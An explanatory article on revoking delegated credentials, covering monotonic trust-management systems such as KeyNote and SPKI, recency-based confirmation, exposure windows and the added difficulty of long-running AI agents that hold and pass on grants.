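# Revoking delegated authority: monotonic credential systems, their alternatives, and long-running software agents

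## What a grant, a delegation and a monotonic system are

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource. In a small system, an administrator keeps a list of users and their rights, programs check requests against it, and the administrator can take away a right by deleting a line. Large systems rarely use a single list. Companies, departments and programs pass rights on to one another, often without telling the resource's owner, and the service that receives a request may have no record of the sender, so it relies on signed statements that the sender provides. Revocation, the withdrawal of a right before it would have ended by itself, is much harder in this setting because the signed statements are already outside the owner's control. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision,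 make the problem more pressing because they collect such rights as they work and pass some of them to other programs.

### Principals, credentials and chains

A *principal* is anything that can issue, hold or use authority, such as a person, an organization, a cryptographic key or a running program. A *grant* is a statement by one principal that another may do something. To let strangers rely on a grant, the issuer signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the text since. A signed grant is a *credential*.

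Conventional certificates bind a key to a name. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996) objected in *Decentralized Trust Management* that a name doesn't tell a service whether it can trust the key for a particular purpose, so somebody must still maintain a table of what each name may do. Their credentials bind keys directly to actions. A company could authorize a key to sign purchase orders up to $500 by itself, and up to $5,000 with a countersignature from another authorized key, without naming anyone.

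A *delegation* is a grant by a principal whose own authority was granted to it. The *verifier* is the service that receives a request with its credentials and decides whether to allow it. Delegations form chains, and to start a chain the verifier needs at least one principal whose authority it accepts without a further grant. That principal is the *root*.

Suppose a company, O, keeps its sales data with a storage service. O grants a manager agent, M, the right to export the data and to pass that right on. M delegates the right to a worker agent, W. Both credentials run from 09:00 to 17:00. At 11:00 W sends the storage service a signed export request along with the two credentials. The service checks the signatures, checks that the current time is within both validity periods, and checks that the credentials form an unbroken chain from O to M to W in which every link covers the requested action.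 All the checks pass, so the service allows the export. O doesn't need to know that W exists, which is much of the appeal of delegating this way.

Suppose O revokes M's grant at 12:00. If a delegated right lasts only as long as the right it came from, W should not be able to export at 13:00. But if O has also granted the right to W directly, for the same hours, W may go on exporting until 17:00, because the direct grant does not depend on M's.

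| Time of W's request | W's only grant comes from M | W also has a direct grant from O |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | allow | allow |
| 13:00, after O revokes M's grant | refuse | allow |
| 17:30, after all credentials expire | refuse | refuse |

This pair of cases follows the opening example in a preprint on what systems of AI agents must remember about permissions, *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). *ResidualAuth* treats the grants as a *delegation graph*, with principals as nodes and grants as arrows, and counts a principal as authorized when some path of arrows leads to it from the root. Before noon, authority reaches the same principals in both cases, from O to M and W, and from M to W. An administrator therefore cannot work out the right answer for 13:00 from a record of who may do what at 11:00.

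O also cannot delete W's copy of a credential, which is just a string of data, or any other copies W may have made. At 13:00 W can present exactly the same two credentials it presented at 11:00, and their signatures will still be valid and their dates will not have expired. For revocation to have any effect, the verifier has to give a different answer to the same evidence.

### Monotonic in credentials, monotonic in time

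In mathematics, a function is monotonic (more precisely, monotonically increasing) if its output never goes down when its input goes up. Logicians call reasoning monotonic if adding premises never invalidates a conclusion, as in ordinary deductive logic. Everyday reasoning is often nonmonotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) opens with the stock example of a bird named Tweety. People who are told only that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, then retract that conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. A nonmonotonic logic is a formal system that permits such retractions.

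Many credential systems are monotonic by design, which means that adding a credential can add to what others may do but never turns an allowed request into a refused one. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy wrote "Trust is monotonic" to describe this property in their prototype, PolicyMaker. *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1999), the specification of PolicyMaker's successor, calls the property *assertion monotonicity*.

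One reason to design a system this way is that networks lose messages. If credentials can only help a request, a lost credential can at worst cause a wrongful refusal, which is annoying but safe. Another is that the requester may choose which credentials the verifier sees. In SPKI, a proposed standard for credentials of this type, the requester assembles the credentials and the verifier only checks them, as Halpern and van der Meyden explain in *A logical reconstruction of SPKI*. A requester that chooses its own evidence will leave out anything that counts against it, so if some fourth document in W's possession could make its request fail, W would not send it.

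None of this concerns time, and here the word causes a good deal of confusion. Write D(C, q, t) for the verifier's decision on request q, given the set of credentials C, at time t. There are two properties to keep apart:

- The system is monotonic in credentials if, whenever D(C, q, t) is "allow" and C′ contains everything in C, D(C′, q, t) is also "allow".
- The system is monotonic in time if, whenever D(C, q, t) is "allow" and t′ is later than t, D(C, q, t′) is also "allow".

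The first definition fixes the time and adds credentials, while the second fixes the credentials and lets time pass. The storage service described so far checks only signatures, dates and chains. At 11:00 it allows W's export on two credentials. If anyone adds a third credential of any sort, the original chain is still there, so the service still allows the export. At 17:30 it refuses the same request on the same two credentials because they have expired. The service is therefore monotonic in credentials but nonmonotonic in time, even though nobody has revoked anything yet. Halpern and van der Meyden observe the same of SPKI and add that validity periods alone are enough to produce this behaviour.

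The reverse combination is also possible, so neither property implies the other. Suppose a verifier accepts undated credentials and signed blacklist entries, and refuses any request whose chain contains a blacklisted grant. Its answer for a fixed set of documents never changes, but adding a blacklist entry to the set can turn an allowed request into a refused one.

Expiry is easier to handle than revocation because anyone who reads a credential can see when it will expire. Revocation can invalidate the credential before that date, which Li and Feigenbaum call *temporal nonmonotonicity* in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*. M's credential, for example, is valid at 11:59 and invalid at 12:01, although its text has not changed.

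(Usage varies between papers. Choi and colleagues reserve "monotone" for a regime in which principals can issue and use grants but never revoke them. By that standard any system with revocation is nonmonotonic, whatever it does with an extra credential.)

The two properties conflict at noon in the example. Suppose O signs a notice withdrawing M's grant, and the notice reaches the storage service along with the other documents. If the service is monotonic in credentials, adding the notice cannot make it refuse a request from W that it would otherwise allow. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy handled revocation outside their decision engine. In their procedure, the application checks that nobody has revoked the certificates before submitting them. Somebody still has to carry out that check, which is unusual because it must establish that something has not happened.

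### Proving that nobody has revoked a grant

W can prove that O granted M the right to export by producing the credential, which settles the question regardless of what else the verifier does not know. A signed notice from O proves that O has revoked the grant, but it is harder to prove that O has not.

Database researchers met the same difficulty in the 1970s. An airline database lists the flights that exist but not those that don't, which are far too numerous. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of a user who searches for an entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, finds none, and concludes that the flight does not make that connection. The corresponding rule of inference is negation as failure, which lets one infer not-P if every possible proof of P fails (Clark, 1978, *Negation as Failure*).

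The rule is reliable only if the database is complete. Reiter stated that leaving negative facts implicit presumes total knowledge of the domain, an assumption he thought warranted in most applications. An airline, for example, knows its own timetable. If the timetable has gaps, a failed search shows only that the database has no matching entry. The inference is also nonmonotonic in the logician's sense, because adding the missing entry invalidates the earlier conclusion.

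The storage service is in the same position as the airline's customer. At 12:05 it searches its records for a revocation of M's grant and finds none. Perhaps O has not revoked the grant. Perhaps O revoked it at 12:00 and the notice is still on its way, or W, which has an export to finish, controls a machine on the route and has dropped the notice. The service's records are the same in all of these cases. Li and Feigenbaum observe that a verifier needs complete and current information about revocations to conclude safely that nobody has revoked the grant. A complete list of revocations up to 11:59 would not be enough, because it would not include one that O made at 12:00.

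A verifier that is missing a grant may refuse a request it should have allowed, while one that is missing a revocation will allow a request it should have refused. Assertion monotonicity therefore makes it safe to lose a grant, but not to lose a revocation.

### Expiry, attenuation and cancellation

Several other ways of limiting authority resemble revocation closely enough that people sometimes use them in its place.

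The issuer sets a credential's expiry when issuing it, and the verifier can enforce it with a clock, without receiving a message from anyone. But O must decide at 09:00 how long M should have the right, and events at noon cannot change that decision. O revokes a credential because of something it has learned since issuing it, perhaps that a thief has M's private key or that M no longer needs the data.

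*Attenuation* means delegating only part of the authority one holds. In an example from Blaze (2009), in *Trust Management*, a policy lets the holder of one key spend amounts below 50,000. That holder signs a credential letting a second key spend amounts below 10,000 but keeps the larger limit. In the same way, M could have let W export only the March figures. This limits the damage W can do, but M has to think of it when delegating. In a system that is monotonic in credentials, a narrower credential issued later takes nothing back. If M gives W the right to all the sales data at 10:00 and a March-only credential at 11:00, W holds both and will present the broader one. Similarly, in Halpern and van der Meyden's reading of SPKI, if two certificates differ only in whether the holder may delegate, the more generous one prevails.

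Cancelling a task is different again, because it is meant to stop the work and doesn't remove the authority to do it. Even if O told W at noon to stop exporting and W's process exited, the credentials would still be valid until 17:00 for any other program that had a copy of them and of W's key. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that two protocols, the Model Context Protocol (which connects models to tools) and Agent2Agent (which connects agents to one another), treat cancellation as a cooperative request. An acknowledgement shows that an endpoint accepted or attempted the cancellation, but not that the underlying work has stopped.

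Revoking a credential also does not necessarily stop work already started with it. Suppose W placed an export job in a provider's queue at 11:50, and the provider checks W's credentials only when it accepts the job. The job may run at 14:00, two hours after O revoked M's grant. Zhu and Wang describe a controller that receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the initiating token and sees the local process exit, yet a message already in a remote queue still takes effect. Deleting the remote worker would be a poor remedy, because the worker may also be serving a second root that has revoked nothing. W is in this position in the variant of the example, where it holds one grant that O has undermined and another that O still supports.

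### Three open questions

Can a monotonic credential system withdraw authority at all, given that no document O adds can cause W's allowed request to be refused? How do systems that give up this guarantee and let new information remove authority reach a decision, and what are the drawbacks? What more does revocation require when the holder is a long-running agent, which may gather grants from several principals over hours or days, delegate parts of them, and leave queued jobs that remain after it stops?

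Most work on the first two questions is in the access-control literature, which goes back decades. There is little work on the third, and it is recent, mostly preprints from 2026 with small evaluations. Choi and colleagues compared models on sets of 16 or 32 paired cases, and Zhu and Wang's test suite has 17 registered outcomes.

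## How monotonic credential systems reach a decision

KeyNote's specification, RFC 2704, gives exact rules for turning a set of credentials into an answer. An application gives KeyNote the keys that signed the request, a list of attributes describing the requested action, an ordered list of possible answers, and the policies and credentials to consider. KeyNote returns one of the possible answers. Blaze and colleagues point out in the specification that this answer is only advice, and nothing prevents an application from ignoring it.

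### One request, step by step

Policies and credentials share one format, and the specification calls both *assertions*. The Authorizer field of an assertion names the principal making the grant, the Licensees field names those who receive it, and the Conditions field contains tests on the attributes of the action. A policy has the word POLICY, the root of delegation, as its authorizer. Unlike a credential, a policy needs no signature, because it comes from the service itself.

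The specification's main example concerns company spending. The possible answers, from lowest to highest, are Reject, ApproveAndLog and Approve. A policy authorizes the chief financial officer's key for spending under $10,000. The officer has signed a credential that authorizes the vice president when acting together with any one of five middle managers. The credential gives Approve for amounts below $2,500 and ApproveAndLog for amounts from $2,500 up to $7,500. The vice president and one manager sign a request to spend $5,500.

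KeyNote works out a value for every principal and every assertion involved:

- A principal that signed the request has the highest value. Any other principal has the highest value among the assertions it has authored, or the lowest possible value if it has authored none.
- An assertion has the lower of its Conditions value and its Licensees value.
- The Conditions value is the highest value among the tests that succeed, or the lowest possible value if none succeeds.
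- The Licensees value combines the values of the principals named there. "A and B" takes the lower of the two, "A or B" the higher, and "K of the following" the K-th highest.
- The answer to the request is the value of POLICY.

Both signers have the value Approve, so the Licensees value of the officer's credential is Approve. The amount fails the test for sums under $2,500 but passes the test for sums under $7,500, so the Conditions value is ApproveAndLog. The credential's value is the lower of the two, ApproveAndLog, and the officer's key takes that value. The policy's condition holds, so POLICY also has the value ApproveAndLog. If two middle managers had signed without the vice president, one side of the "and" would have been Reject, and the final result would also have been Reject.

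Assertion monotonicity follows from these rules. Each step takes a maximum, a minimum or a K-th highest value, and none of these can fall when one of its inputs rises. A new assertion adds one entry to the list whose maximum is its authorizer's value. That value therefore stays the same or rises, and so does every value that depends on it, up to POLICY's. This holds as long as the attributes of the action stay fixed.

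In the same example, KeyNote ranks ApproveAndLog below Approve, so another assertion can override a logging requirement even if the company thinks of it as a safeguard. A single manager may spend between $100 and $500 with a log entry, while a separate policy lets any two managers spend up to $1,000 without one. If two managers request $150, the second policy raises the answer from ApproveAndLog to Approve, and no log entry is required.

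### The export chain before and after noon

The grants from the storage example look like this as simplified KeyNote assertions:

```
Authorizer: "POLICY"
Licensees:  O
Conditions: action == "export";

Authorizer: O
Licensees:  M
Conditions: action == "export" && time >= "09:00" && time < "17:00";
Signature:  (O's signature)

Authorizer: M
Licensees:  W
Conditions: action == "export" && time >= "09:00" && time < "17:00";
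Signature:  (M's signature)
```

KeyNote has no field for permission to delegate. Because M's value depends on the assertions M has written, M can pass on whatever it holds unless O writes a condition to prevent it.

W signs an export request, and the service asks KeyNote to choose between "refuse" and "allow". Working up from W to the policy gives these values:

| | 11:00 | 13:00, after O revokes M's grant | 17:30 |
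|---|---|---|---|
| W, which signed the request | allow | allow | allow |
| M, through its credential for W | allow | allow | refuse |
| O, through its credential for M | allow | allow | refuse |
| POLICY, and so the answer | allow | allow | refuse |

Only the time changes between 11:00 and 13:00, because O's decision at noon is not an input. Both times pass the same tests.

O could try to stop M from exporting by signing another assertion about M, with the condition `action == "export" -> "refuse"`. That assertion has the value "refuse", but O's value is the maximum over everything O has signed, including the morning's credential, so it is still "allow".

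The same thing can happen inside a single credential. In *Experience with the KeyNote Trust Management System*, Blaze, Ioannidis and Keromytis give a credential for network connections with one clause that returns "true" for two approved encryption algorithms and another that returns "false" for a particular authentication algorithm. A connection that uses an approved encryption algorithm and that authentication algorithm gets "true". They planned an "except" construct to let a credential's author exclude such cases, but it would not have let O alter a credential it had already signed.

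According to its specification, KeyNote provides no revocation service, though an author can make a credential expire by including a date test in its conditions, as O and M did. Applications that need revocation can use KeyNote to help express their revocation policies, and the specification announces a later document on the subject. After seven years of work with PolicyMaker and KeyNote, Blaze and colleagues reported that revocation was perhaps the feature users requested most. In 2009 Blaze still listed it among the things the classic model of trust management does not address.

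### Why the designers accepted this

Suppose C is the set of all relevant credentials and W submits only some of them, C′. In a monotonic system the answer on C′ can never be higher than the answer on C, so W gains nothing by withholding a credential. If the answer on C′ is "allow", no unseen credential could change it, so the verifier can decide without searching for others.

The argument does not apply to revocation notices. A notice has no effect inside KeyNote, but W still has a reason to withhold it from an application that checks for revocations before calling KeyNote.

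Extra credentials do no harm, so it also matters little who collects them. The specification allows the requester, the application or a network service to do it, and unsuitable credentials cannot cause a wrongful approval as long as the policy and the attributes are correct. Collecting them can be awkward in practice, because W needs O's credential for M as well as its own, and somebody has to give it a copy. In *The Role of Trust Management in Distributed Systems Security*, Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues list the automatic discovery of such intermediate credentials first among the problems they had not yet addressed.

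Blaze and colleagues also defend monotonicity as prudent, because a user must present enough positive evidence to perform a dangerous action and a lack of negative evidence is never sufficient. By contrast, SPKI at the time included simple revocation lists, and REFEREE, a system for web browsing, allowed nonmonotonic policies outright. Blaze and colleagues thought it unclear whether REFEREE's extra expressive power justified the work of building and analysing a more complex system. One of their goals for PolicyMaker had been an engine small enough to analyse.

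### How hard it is to check a proof

KeyNote's condition language has no loops, so evaluating an assertion takes resources in proportion to its length. In PolicyMaker, an assertion could be any program. These programs shared a list of approvals called the blackboard. Each program read the approvals already there and could add its own, including conditional ones.

Conditional approvals are useful when two parties wait for each other. Suppose a policy requires both A and B to approve a large expense, but each will approve only if the other does. With plain yes-or-no answers, neither could go first. In PolicyMaker, A's program writes that A approves if B does, and B's program writes the converse. PolicyMaker then runs each program again, and each can now approve unconditionally. So the checker may have to run programs several times, and in the right order. It must determine whether some finite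 sequence of runs ends with the policy's approval of the request on the blackboard.

*Compliance Checking in the PolicyMaker Trust Management System* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Strauss, 1998) analyzes how hard this question is under various restrictions. A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm can answer every case correctly. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time stays within a fixed power of the input size. The paper's *NP-hard* problems can be solved in principle, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them.

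| Restrictions | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Each assertion runs in polynomial time and has a bounded set of outputs; the proof has a bounded number of runs | NP-hard |
| The whole proof runs in polynomial time | NP-complete (NP-hard, but a proposed proof is quick to check) |
| Each assertion is monotonic and runs in polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Each assertion is monotonic and authentic, runs in polynomial time and has a bounded set of outputs | Polynomial time |

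Without restrictions, the problem is undecidable because a checker cannot tell whether an arbitrary program will halt. Even if every program is fast, finding the right order in which to run them is hard. The proof uses a puzzle called the bounded Post correspondence problem. Given two lists of strings, a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …, the solver must find a short sequence of positions for which the a-strings joined together equal the b-strings joined together. Blaze and colleagues turned each pair of strings into a credential that writes the pair on the blackboard, and wrote a policy that approves only if the two joined strings match. Finding a proof of compliance then requires solving the puzzle. The policy is not monotonic, because adding another pair to the blackboard can break a match.

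Requiring monotonicity removes this difficulty but is not enough by itself. The time limit on each assertion depends on how much it has to read, and a monotonic assertion can add a huge number of entries to the blackboard. Blaze and colleagues constructed one that fills the blackboard with on the order of 2^(n²) entries after n runs. A monotonic policy that reads all of these entries can solve the puzzle by brute force within its time limit.

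In the case that PolicyMaker implements, each of the n assertions can approve at most m different actions. Each is also *authentic*, which means that it never writes an approval in another assertion's name. The checker runs all n assertions in a fixed order for mn rounds and never erases an entry from the blackboard. At most mn approvals can appear there, and if one round adds nothing, later rounds will add nothing, so mn rounds are enough. A fixed order is safe because in a monotonic system an earlier approval cannot prevent a later one. If s is the maximum size of an entry and each assertion takes time proportional to the c-th power of the size of its input, the total time is at most of order mn²(nms)^c.

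The checker discards any assertion that it catches breaking the rules, but it can miss one that behaves monotonically on every blackboard that arises during the check but not on others. If a proof depends on such an assertion, the only remaining guarantee is that the checker will finish. Policy authors therefore have to know which issuers they can trust to write proper assertions.

KeyNote inherits PolicyMaker's guarantees because its evaluation method is a restricted form of PolicyMaker's. The hardness results apply to assertions that may be almost arbitrary programs, so they are not an argument against revocation lists, where looking up one grant is quick. But with a revocation list, a decision based on only some of the documents is no longer guaranteed to hold once the rest arrive.

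### Predicting who could gain a right

Compliance checking uses a fixed set of credentials to decide one request. An owner may also want to know who could gain access later, as other people keep granting and delegating it. Researchers call this the *safety* problem, a term from *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976). The paper models access as a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object and rights in the cells. Commands check that certain rights are present and then add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. The safety problem is to decide whether a given subject can ever acquire a particular right to an object. The paper proves that no algorithm can do this in general.

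Safety is undecidable even when deletion is forbidden and rights can only accumulate. Harrison and Ruzzo studied such systems in *Monotonic Protection Systems* (1978). "Monotonic" here means that the table only grows, which is different from assertion monotonicity and closer to what Choi and colleagues call "monotone". Lecture slides from Purdue University trace the undecidability result to the Post correspondence problem, this time without a bound on the length of the solution. According to another set of course slides, *Decidability* (2014), safety becomes decidable if each command in such a system also tests no more than one condition. Forbidding the creation of new subjects and objects makes it decidable too, though deciding it still takes a great deal of computation.

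Even specialists have assumed monotonicity where it does not hold. *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) corrects a proof in the 1976 paper about systems whose commands each perform a single operation. The original proof wrongly assumed that such systems are monotonic for the purpose of safety analysis.

Monotonicity is far more useful in the credential languages analysed in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2005). In these languages principals define *roles*, which are sets of principals. A statement can put a principal in a role, include one role in another, or admit only those who belong to two roles at once. It can also admit everyone chosen by the members of some role, such as everyone a manager has given access. The owner specifies which roles may gain new statements and which may lose existing ones, and these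 limits do not depend on what has happened so far.

In their example, a company gives its managers access to a resource and lets them share it, but only with employees. Alice is a manager and has shared her access with Bob, a programmer. The human resources department may appoint new managers but, for the purpose of the analysis, will not dismiss any.

To find out who is certain to keep access, Li and colleagues delete every statement that anyone could remove. Because the language is monotonic, whoever still has access in this smallest state has it in every state the system could reach. Alice still has access, but Bob does not, because Alice could revoke her grant to him. To find out who might gain access, they treat every role that may grow as if it already contained everyone. Eve, an outsider, has access in this largest state because the company could appoint her as a manager. Both calculations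 take time at most proportional to the cube of the number of statements.

Other questions have no single worst case to examine. The company might want a guarantee that everyone with access is an employee. Giving access to one more person could break this rule, and so could removing someone from the list of employees, so checking the smallest or largest state is not enough. Li and colleagues found that the question takes polynomial time in their simplest language. It becomes coNP-complete (as hard as NP-complete problems, with yes and no exchanged) if a role may require membership of two others. If a role may depend on choices made by members of another role, it becomes PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still. With both features it remains decidable, but the upper bound they proved is exponential.

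In this analysis, revoking a grant means removing a statement from the combined statements of all principals, which takes effect at once. The company can therefore learn from the analysis that Alice can end Bob's access, but not whether a server that receives Bob's old copy of her credential will refuse him.

### Where a revocation can enter

With the policy unchanged, the answer to W's request can change from "allow" to "refuse" only if a credential is missing or a condition is false. W will not leave out the credential that O gave M. If the storage service has learned of the revocation, it can remove that credential before calling KeyNote, but then it must read and check the credentials itself, which KeyNote was supposed to do for it.

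Conditions are more flexible, because the application can supply any attributes. O could have made M's credential depend on an attribute called `m_status`, which the service fills in from its own records, but O would have had to include this test when it signed the credential at 09:00. KeyNote treats an unset attribute as an empty string, so if the service has no information about M, the condition `m_status != "revoked"` succeeds and `m_status == "current"` fails. KeyNote therefore allows negation, but only in tests on attributes, and no condition can test for the absence of a credential.

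Blaze and colleagues suggested that a future version of KeyNote could treat a revocation server as another licensee. O's credential would name "M and the server", so M's signature, or a chain leading from M, would no longer be enough on its own. They say a request would go ahead if the server "did not indicate to us that the credential had been marked as invalid". It is unclear from this wording what should happen when the server does not answer. KeyNote's existing rule assigns the lowest value to a licensee for which it can find no value, so it would refuse the request. W would then gain nothing by blocking the server's messages, but no export could run while the server was down.

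## Withdrawing authority by requiring recent confirmation

When a revocation server must approve every request, the verifier can rely on a positive statement instead of inferring validity from the absence of a revocation notice. If the verifier accepts a signed confirmation from a few minutes earlier, no server has to be on call. O can then revoke M's authority by no longer confirming it. Li and Feigenbaum build on this to argue that revocation fits within monotonic reasoning.

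### Certificates as dated statements

Li and Feigenbaum propose reading O's credential for M as "At 09:00, O believed that M may export the data from 09:00 to 17:00." This remains true whatever O decides later, because it only describes what O believed at 09:00. The more obvious reading, "M may export the data from 09:00 to 17:00", becomes false if O changes its mind at noon.

In general, a statement in their logic has the form "at time t₀, X believes b to be true from t₁ to t₂". They call t₀ the *fresh time*. The logic has two rules of inference:

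- If X believes at t₀ that b is true throughout some period, X also believes at t₀ that b is true throughout any shorter period within it.
- If X believes b at one time, X believed it at all earlier times too.

Li and Feigenbaum admit that the rule about earlier times does not hold for beliefs in general, but they consider it suitable here. A verifier only needs to check whether O confirmed the grant recently enough, so a later confirmation is at least as good as an earlier one. The logic cannot express disbelief, and it does not relate b to its negation.

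A confirmation gives a credential a later fresh time. If O signs a statement at 11:55 that M's grant still stands, the grant's fresh time moves from 09:00 to 11:55. A complete revocation list can update the fresh times of many credentials at once, since every credential missing from a list issued at 11:55 has a fresh time of at least 11:55. The verifier still needs the credential, because the confirmation does not itself grant authority.

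The verifier chooses a *recency requirement*, d, which is the greatest age of the fresh time that it will accept. To accept a credential at time u, it must establish that at u − d the issuer still believed the credential's content to be true at u. If f is the fresh time, the two rules reduce this to a simple test:

t₁ ≤ u ≤ t₂ and f ≥ u − d

A verifier that doesn't want to check for revocation can set d to infinity, which leaves only the check of the dates.

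Suppose the storage service requires a confirmation no more than 30 minutes old. O confirms M's grant every 15 minutes, most recently at 11:55, and revokes it at 12:00. M then sends its own export requests, which need only O's credential.

| Time of M's request | Earliest acceptable fresh time | Actual fresh time | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:58 | 11:28 | 11:55 | allow |
| 12:10 | 11:40 | 11:55 | allow |
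| 12:25 | 11:55 | 11:55 | allow |
| 12:26 | 11:56 | 11:55 | refuse |

The service does not need notice that O revoked the grant. It would also refuse at 12:26 if O's computer had broken down at noon, because the refusal results from time passing without a new confirmation. Only the latest confirmation matters, and an extra document can make the latest fresh time later but never earlier. The service is therefore monotonic in credentials, and M gains nothing by withholding a confirmation.

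### How long a revoked grant keeps working

The *exposure window* is the time between a revocation and the moment the verifier begins to refuse. In the example it is 25 minutes. More generally, suppose O revokes at time r and confirms nothing afterwards. The service goes on accepting until f + d, or until the credential expires at t₂ if that comes sooner. The window is therefore

min(f + d, t₂) − r

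or zero if this is negative. Since O's last confirmation came no later than the revocation, f is at most r, and the window is at most d. It comes close to d when O has confirmed the grant just before revoking it.

How often O confirms limits how short the window can be. If O confirms every 15 minutes and the service requires a confirmation from the last 30 minutes, the latest confirmation is at most 15 minutes old when O revokes. The credential therefore keeps working for another 15 to 30 minutes, unless it expires first. The service can shorten this window by requiring a more recent confirmation, but if the maximum age it allows is shorter than the interval between confirmations, it will refuse requests even when O has not revoked the credential. For example, if O confirmed once an hour and the service kept its 30-minute requirement, it would refuse every request for half of each hour. Li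 and Feigenbaum make the same point about revocation lists.

The danger may also begin long before the revocation. If a thief copies M's key at 10:30 and O finds out at noon, the thief can use it for nearly two hours, until 12:25. Requiring more recent confirmation shortens only the last 25 minutes and takes more messages. *Specifying security protocols and policy constraints in distributed systems*, a patent on revocation through limits on the age of evidence, compares choosing a limit with controlling simultaneous access to shared data. In this comparison, short limits correspond to a pessimistic method, which needs mechanisms that use more resources.

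If a later revocation list gives the time at which O revoked M's grant, the service can at least look up the exports it wrongly accepted after that time. Li and Feigenbaum point out that this procedure can miss a credential that is revoked and then expires between two lists the service obtains, because the credential appears on neither. They suggest that issuers keep revoked credentials on the list for a fixed period after expiry, and that verifiers choose a recency requirement no longer than that period.

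Such checks are easier if revocation is permanent. Some certificate systems let an issuer suspend a certificate and later reactivate it, but Li and Feigenbaum recommend against this because an auditor would then need the whole history of changes. Suspension also breaks their rule about earlier beliefs. If O suspends M's grant from 10:00 to 11:00 and confirms it at 11:55, the rule implies that O stood by it at 10:30, even though the grant was suspended then. They recommend that O instead revoke the grant and issue a new one when needed. *Revocation* (2020), from APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, adds the practical objection that a verifier may discard a revoked certificate for the rest of its validity period, and the issuer cannot reverse that.

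### Several credentials, several clocks

W's export request depends on two credentials, and each must pass the test. If O last confirmed M's grant at 11:55 and M last confirmed W's at 11:40, the chain passes until 12:10, when M's confirmation of W's grant becomes too old. In general, a chain passes until any one of its credentials fails.

A longer chain does not lengthen the exposure window. Once O revokes M's grant, the credential O issued to M fails within 30 minutes, even if M keeps confirming W's. But each additional credential needs its own confirmations, and a missing confirmation anywhere in the chain causes a refusal. If each credential needs one every 15 minutes, O and M together must produce 64 confirmations over the eight hours.

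Delays do add up if an intermediary summarizes the chain. Suppose O and M both confirmed their credentials at 11:55. At 12:20 a gateway checks the chain, finds the confirmations recent enough, and signs a statement dated 12:20 that W may export. A service that applies its 30-minute requirement to this statement would accept it until 12:50, 50 minutes after O revoked the grant. To prevent this, the gateway must give its statement the oldest fresh time among the credentials it used.

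SPKI has a comparable rule for validity periods. According to Halpern and van der Meyden, it reduces two consecutive grants to one that covers only the actions and the period common to both. A grant produced this way cannot outlast any of the certificates it was derived from.

An owner who wants to limit the age of evidence may not know in advance which credentials a chain will contain, just as O didn't know about W. *Nonmonotonicity in Trust Management* (Pikulski, 2012) addresses this problem in the RT framework, a family of languages for role-based policies and credentials presented in *Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough). In Pikulski's approach, policy authors state freshness requirements in the policy, and a *freshness graph* propagates them along the chain.

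Pikulski and Sacha (2015), in *Freshness Constraints Semantics of RT Framework Credentials*, define a freshness constraint as how long a credential counts as valid after its last check. The verifier then doesn't have to contact every issuer on every request, which they consider too heavy a load for some systems. *Freshness Constraints in the RT Framework* calls the resulting system temporally monotonic and applies the model to a sample scenario. As with Li and Feigenbaum's test, this makes time an explicit part of the reasoning without keeping a credential valid forever.

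These calculations assume that all clocks agree. Halpern and van der Meyden acknowledge that their logic implicitly assumes a global clock. Suppose O's clock is two minutes fast and the service's is two minutes slow. O stamps its 11:55 confirmation 11:57, and the service accepts it until its own clock reads 12:27, when the true time is 12:29. If each clock can be wrong by up to e, the exposure window can be as long as d + 2e. To keep the window within 30 minutes when each clock can be off by two minutes, the service must set its requirement to 26 minutes. Errors in the opposite direction cause early refusals, and anyone able to set the service's clock back can keep a revoked grant in use.

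### Who chooses the requirement

Rivest's *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998) argued that the verifier must set the recency requirement, because the verifier bears the risk of a wrong decision. In one of the paper's examples, an electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room may require proof of employment no more than a day old. A company that publishes a revocation list once a week can't supply that proof.

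Rivest also wanted the requester to collect the evidence. A server could reject certificates that are too old and keep no record of the request while the requester gets newer ones. This makes the server less vulnerable to attacks that try to overload it. He thought the simplest evidence was a newly issued certificate. For example, an employee fired yesterday can still show last month's certificate but can't get one dated today.

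Reissuing credentials frequently can replace confirmation. If O gave M a new credential every 15 minutes, each valid for 30 minutes, the worst-case exposure window would again be 30 minutes. O would then choose the window, whereas a recency requirement lets each verifier choose its own.

Issuers may not be willing to reissue certificates that often, so Rivest proposed a certificate with three dates. The issuer guarantees it from the first date to the second and expects it to remain good until the third, although a careful verifier might ask for a newer one after the second date. Nobody should accept it after the third date. For example, O could guarantee M's credential from 09:00 until 09:30 and expect it to remain good until 17:00. The service might then accept it until 17:00 for small exports but require a certificate that O still guarantees before releasing the full data set.

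Li and Feigenbaum object that the meaning of this certificate is still nonmonotonic between the second and third dates, since "good until 17:00" can go from true to false at noon. Their dated statements avoid this problem. In practice the objection makes little difference during that period, because a careful verifier requires newer evidence under either scheme. The guaranteed period matters more, because O gives up the right to revoke before 09:30 and the service can rely on that promise. Under Li and Feigenbaum's test, the service has evidence only of what O believed some minutes ago and takes the risk that O has since changed its mind.

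Rivest's suggestion that the verifier has the most to lose is also open to doubt. Li and Feigenbaum mostly agree with him but note that an insurer may cover the verifier's losses. The insurer can then set the requirement and ask for proof of compliance when the verifier makes a claim. In the export example, the service makes the decision but O loses the data, so O has good reason to set a maximum age in its own policy rather than leave it to the service.

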